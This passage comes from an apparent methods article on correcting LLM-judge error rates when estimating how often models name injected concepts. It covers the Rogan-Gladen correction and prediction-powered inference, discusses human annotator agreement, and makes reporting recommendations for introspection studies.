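In the example, this gives (9.3% − 5.05%) / (90% − 5.05%), or 5.0%, which is the true rate. The formula is useful for applying known error rates to responses that nobody has labelled. A researcher who has labelled and reweighted a sample of the same responses doesn't need it, because the weighted count of correct names already estimates the true rate.

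In practice, s and f are estimates. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the squared standard error of p is

[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where o is the observed rate, n is the number of responses graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct names that people labelled. When p is 5%, (1 − p)² is about 0.90 and p² is 0.0025, so uncertainty about f matters far more than uncertainty about s. The table shows the resulting 95% intervals for the example, with 50 correct names labelled except in the first row.

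| Wrong names labelled | Interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| None needed, because s and f are known exactly | 2.9% to 7.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.3% to 7.7% |
| 400 | 1.8% to 8.2% |
| 100 | 0% to 10.3% |

With 100 wrong names, the data can't rule out that the model never named a concept correctly. Lee and colleagues recommend using a small pilot sample to decide how to divide the labels. For this grader, their rule means labeling about seven wrong names for every correct one.

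Ignoring the grader and using only the human labels can give an even more precise estimate. If people labelled 150 randomly chosen responses, the interval would be about 3.5 percentage points either way, compared with more than five for the correction with 100 wrong and 50 correct names. Lee and colleagues derive when each method is more precise, assuming that the grader can grade an unlimited number of responses. If the grader is right 95% of the time on both correct and wrong names, the correction is more precise only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. If the grader is right 90% of the time, that range shrinks to between 17% and 83%. Lederman and Mahowald's peak identification rates, 13.9% and 12.9%, are both below that narrower range.

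### When the correction fails

The formula gives a negative rate whenever the observed rate is below f. If a grader with a false acceptance rate of 5% accepts 4% of the names, the result is about −1%. Researchers can report this as zero with an interval, since the observed rate is no higher than the grader's mistakes alone would produce. The formula also divides by J, so when J is small because the grader barely separates correct from wrong names, small sampling errors become large ones.

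A more serious problem arises when the grader's error rates differ between the conditions being compared. Suppose a model correctly names 10% of both concrete and abstract concepts. The grader accepts 90% of the correct names in both groups, but it accepts 3% of the wrong concrete names and 12% of the wrong abstract ones, because abstract words have more words close to them in meaning. The observed rates are then 11.7% for concrete concepts and 19.8% for abstract ones. Correcting both with the average false acceptance rate of 7.5% gives 5.1% and 14.9%. The true rates are equal, but the correction increases the ratio of the abstract rate to the concrete rate from 1.7 to 2.9.

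Layers can differ in the same way. In the earlier example, the grader accepted 39 of 50 near misses and 9 of the other 900 unsuccessful responses. At a layer that produced twice as many near misses, the grader's false acceptance rate would rise from 5% to 9%, even though it used the same rubric and treated each name the same way. A researcher who still used 5% as the false acceptance rate would estimate a naming rate of 9.5% instead of 5%.

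Fiedler found a severe case on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but by the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting those verdicts with the same error rates for both models widened the apparent gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong conclusion, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

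On the mathematics questions, the data were compatible with the two models having the same J. The shared correction still produced a gap of 8.9 points, when the true difference was 0.3. Finding no difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify using the same correction for both models, especially when the models are close. Researchers who compare models, layers or types of concept should label responses from each.

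### Combining human labels with judge verdicts

Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies it to the evaluation of AI systems. In the version called PPI++, the estimate is

p = (rate in the human labels) + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the labelled ones)

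Suppose people label a random 200 of the example's 1,000 responses and find 13 correct names, or 6.5%. The judge accepts 12% of those 200 responses but only 9.3% of all 1,000. The sample evidently has a higher share of successes than the full set, so the human rate is probably too high. The weight λ sets how much of the judge's 2.7-point gap to subtract from it. The best value here is about 0.48, which gives 6.5% + 0.48 × (9.3% − 12%), or about 5.2%.

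λ is larger when the judge is better. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, λ falls to zero and the human rate stays unchanged. The method is therefore safer with a poor judge than the Rogan-Gladen formula, which divides by J. In Fiedler's biology test, it was the only method that put the right model ahead, but it overestimated the lead, at about 14 points.

The gain in precision is often modest. In the example, using the judge's verdicts narrows the interval from about 3 percentage points either way to 2.5, as if people had labelled about 300 responses instead of 200. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests that the method is worthwhile when the squared correlation between the judge and people is at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The squared correlation in the example is 0.41.

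Arawjo also warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores, even when validation shows high agreement with people. In his simulations, such tests reported too many differences that didn't exist. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, this risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Kappa on yes-or-no verdicts was less misleading but didn't remove the risk, so researchers still need to correct the results from a validated judge.

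His software doesn't report statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is much too low for concept injection. If the true naming rate is 5%, a random sample of 15 responses has a 46% chance of containing no correct names.

The labelled responses must also represent the ones under study. Lee and colleagues show that the original form of prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the true rate differs between the labelled and unlabelled responses, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula remains valid as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. Naming rates vary greatly between layers, so labels from layer 37 can't be used with prediction-powered inference to correct the results at layer 21. Most versions of that method also assume that researchers don't choose what to label next based on earlier results.

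### How closely people agree

All these methods treat the human label as correct, but two careful people won't always give the same one. None of the main concept-injection studies appears to report how often two people agree about names. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had one author label every pair.

Human annotators agree closely on short factual answers. In *CLEV*, they agreed on more than 98% of answers in most combinations of model and dataset. Agreement is a little lower when graders apply a rubric to longer answers. In *BLUEX v2*, which uses open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 judgments, with a κ of 0.82. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, three annotators reached a κ of 0.87, and the judge matched their majority label 93.6% of the time.

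People agree less about how close two words are in meaning. In *SimLex-999*, the average rank correlation between two raters was 0.67, where 1 means they put the word pairs in the same order. *SuperSim* (2021), a similar test in Swedish, found the same 0.67 for similarity and 0.73 for relatedness. These correlations aren't comparable with κ, and rating a pair on a scale is harder than accepting or rejecting it. But choosing between "closely related" and "some other concept" also requires judging closeness in meaning, so we should expect more disagreement about "secrecy" than about "dog". The automatic graders show a similar pattern. In the audit by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, two judges agreed with the human labeller at κ = 0.95 and 0.93 on whether an answer named the same thing, but at 0.87 and 0.78 when they also had to separate related answers from unrelated ones.

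Disagreement between human labellers limits the precision of a naming rate. Suppose two labellers each mark 50 of 1,000 responses correct, but only 35 responses are in both sets. They agree on 97% of all responses, with a κ of 0.68. The naming rate is 3.5% if both must accept a name and 6.5% if one is enough. Only clearer labelling rules could narrow that range, not more responses or a better judge. Even then, there may be no fact about whether some names are correct.

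The judge for *BLUEX v2* had not reached this limit, since its κ with the two reviewers was 0.69 and 0.64. Most of its errors were false acceptances, which the researchers prefer to false rejections in a benchmark that ranks models, but which are the worse error in concept injection, where successes are rare. Using several judges cannot replace human annotators either. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that language-model judges agreed with one another less than human annotators did, and judges that do agree may all be too lenient in the same way.

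### What a paper should report

The most useful addition would be the naming rate at each match level. Suppose people had assigned a level to every response in the running example.

| Level | Responses | Number the grader accepts | Naming rate with the cutoff here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 25 | 25 | 2.5% |
| Synonym | 25 | 20 | 5.0% |
| Category | 20 | 16 | 7.0% |
| Associate | 30 | 23 | 10.0% |
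| Unrelated, or no name | 900 | 9 | Not applicable |

The table shows that the grader's 9.3% is too high if only synonyms count as correct, and slightly too low if associates also count. It also shows that the grader hardly distinguishes synonyms from associates, which you couldn't tell from κ or the overall score.

Lindsey, Macar et al., and Lederman and Mahowald all already print their judges' instructions and name the judge model. Papers should also report the exact version of the judge, both of its error rates for naming, with intervals, and the number of human labels used to estimate them. Fiedler asks researchers to state whether each rate is raw or corrected and which sources of randomness its interval covers. If J is low or differs between the models being compared, he recommends making a weaker claim and warns against choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

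Other people can apply a different rubric to the raw responses if the researchers include the failures. *OWMI*, the software for Ferrara's introspection framework, calculates results both with and without the answers it couldn't read. Ferrara excluded one model because only 5 of its 384 trials could be scored.

Papers should also state whether they used the same grader to choose the injection settings. Macar and colleagues used the layer and strength with the highest introspection rate, as measured by their judge. Lederman and Mahowald used their judge to assess coherence and detection, and kept only strengths at which at least 5% of responses were coherent at every layer and detection peaked at 25% or more. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose their settings by exact matching on the selection concepts. Choosing the setting with the highest judge score tends to favour one where the judge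 happened to accept more wrong names than usual. Human labels pooled from all settings would then understate the false acceptance rate at the setting used for the headline result, so the labelled sample should come from that setting.
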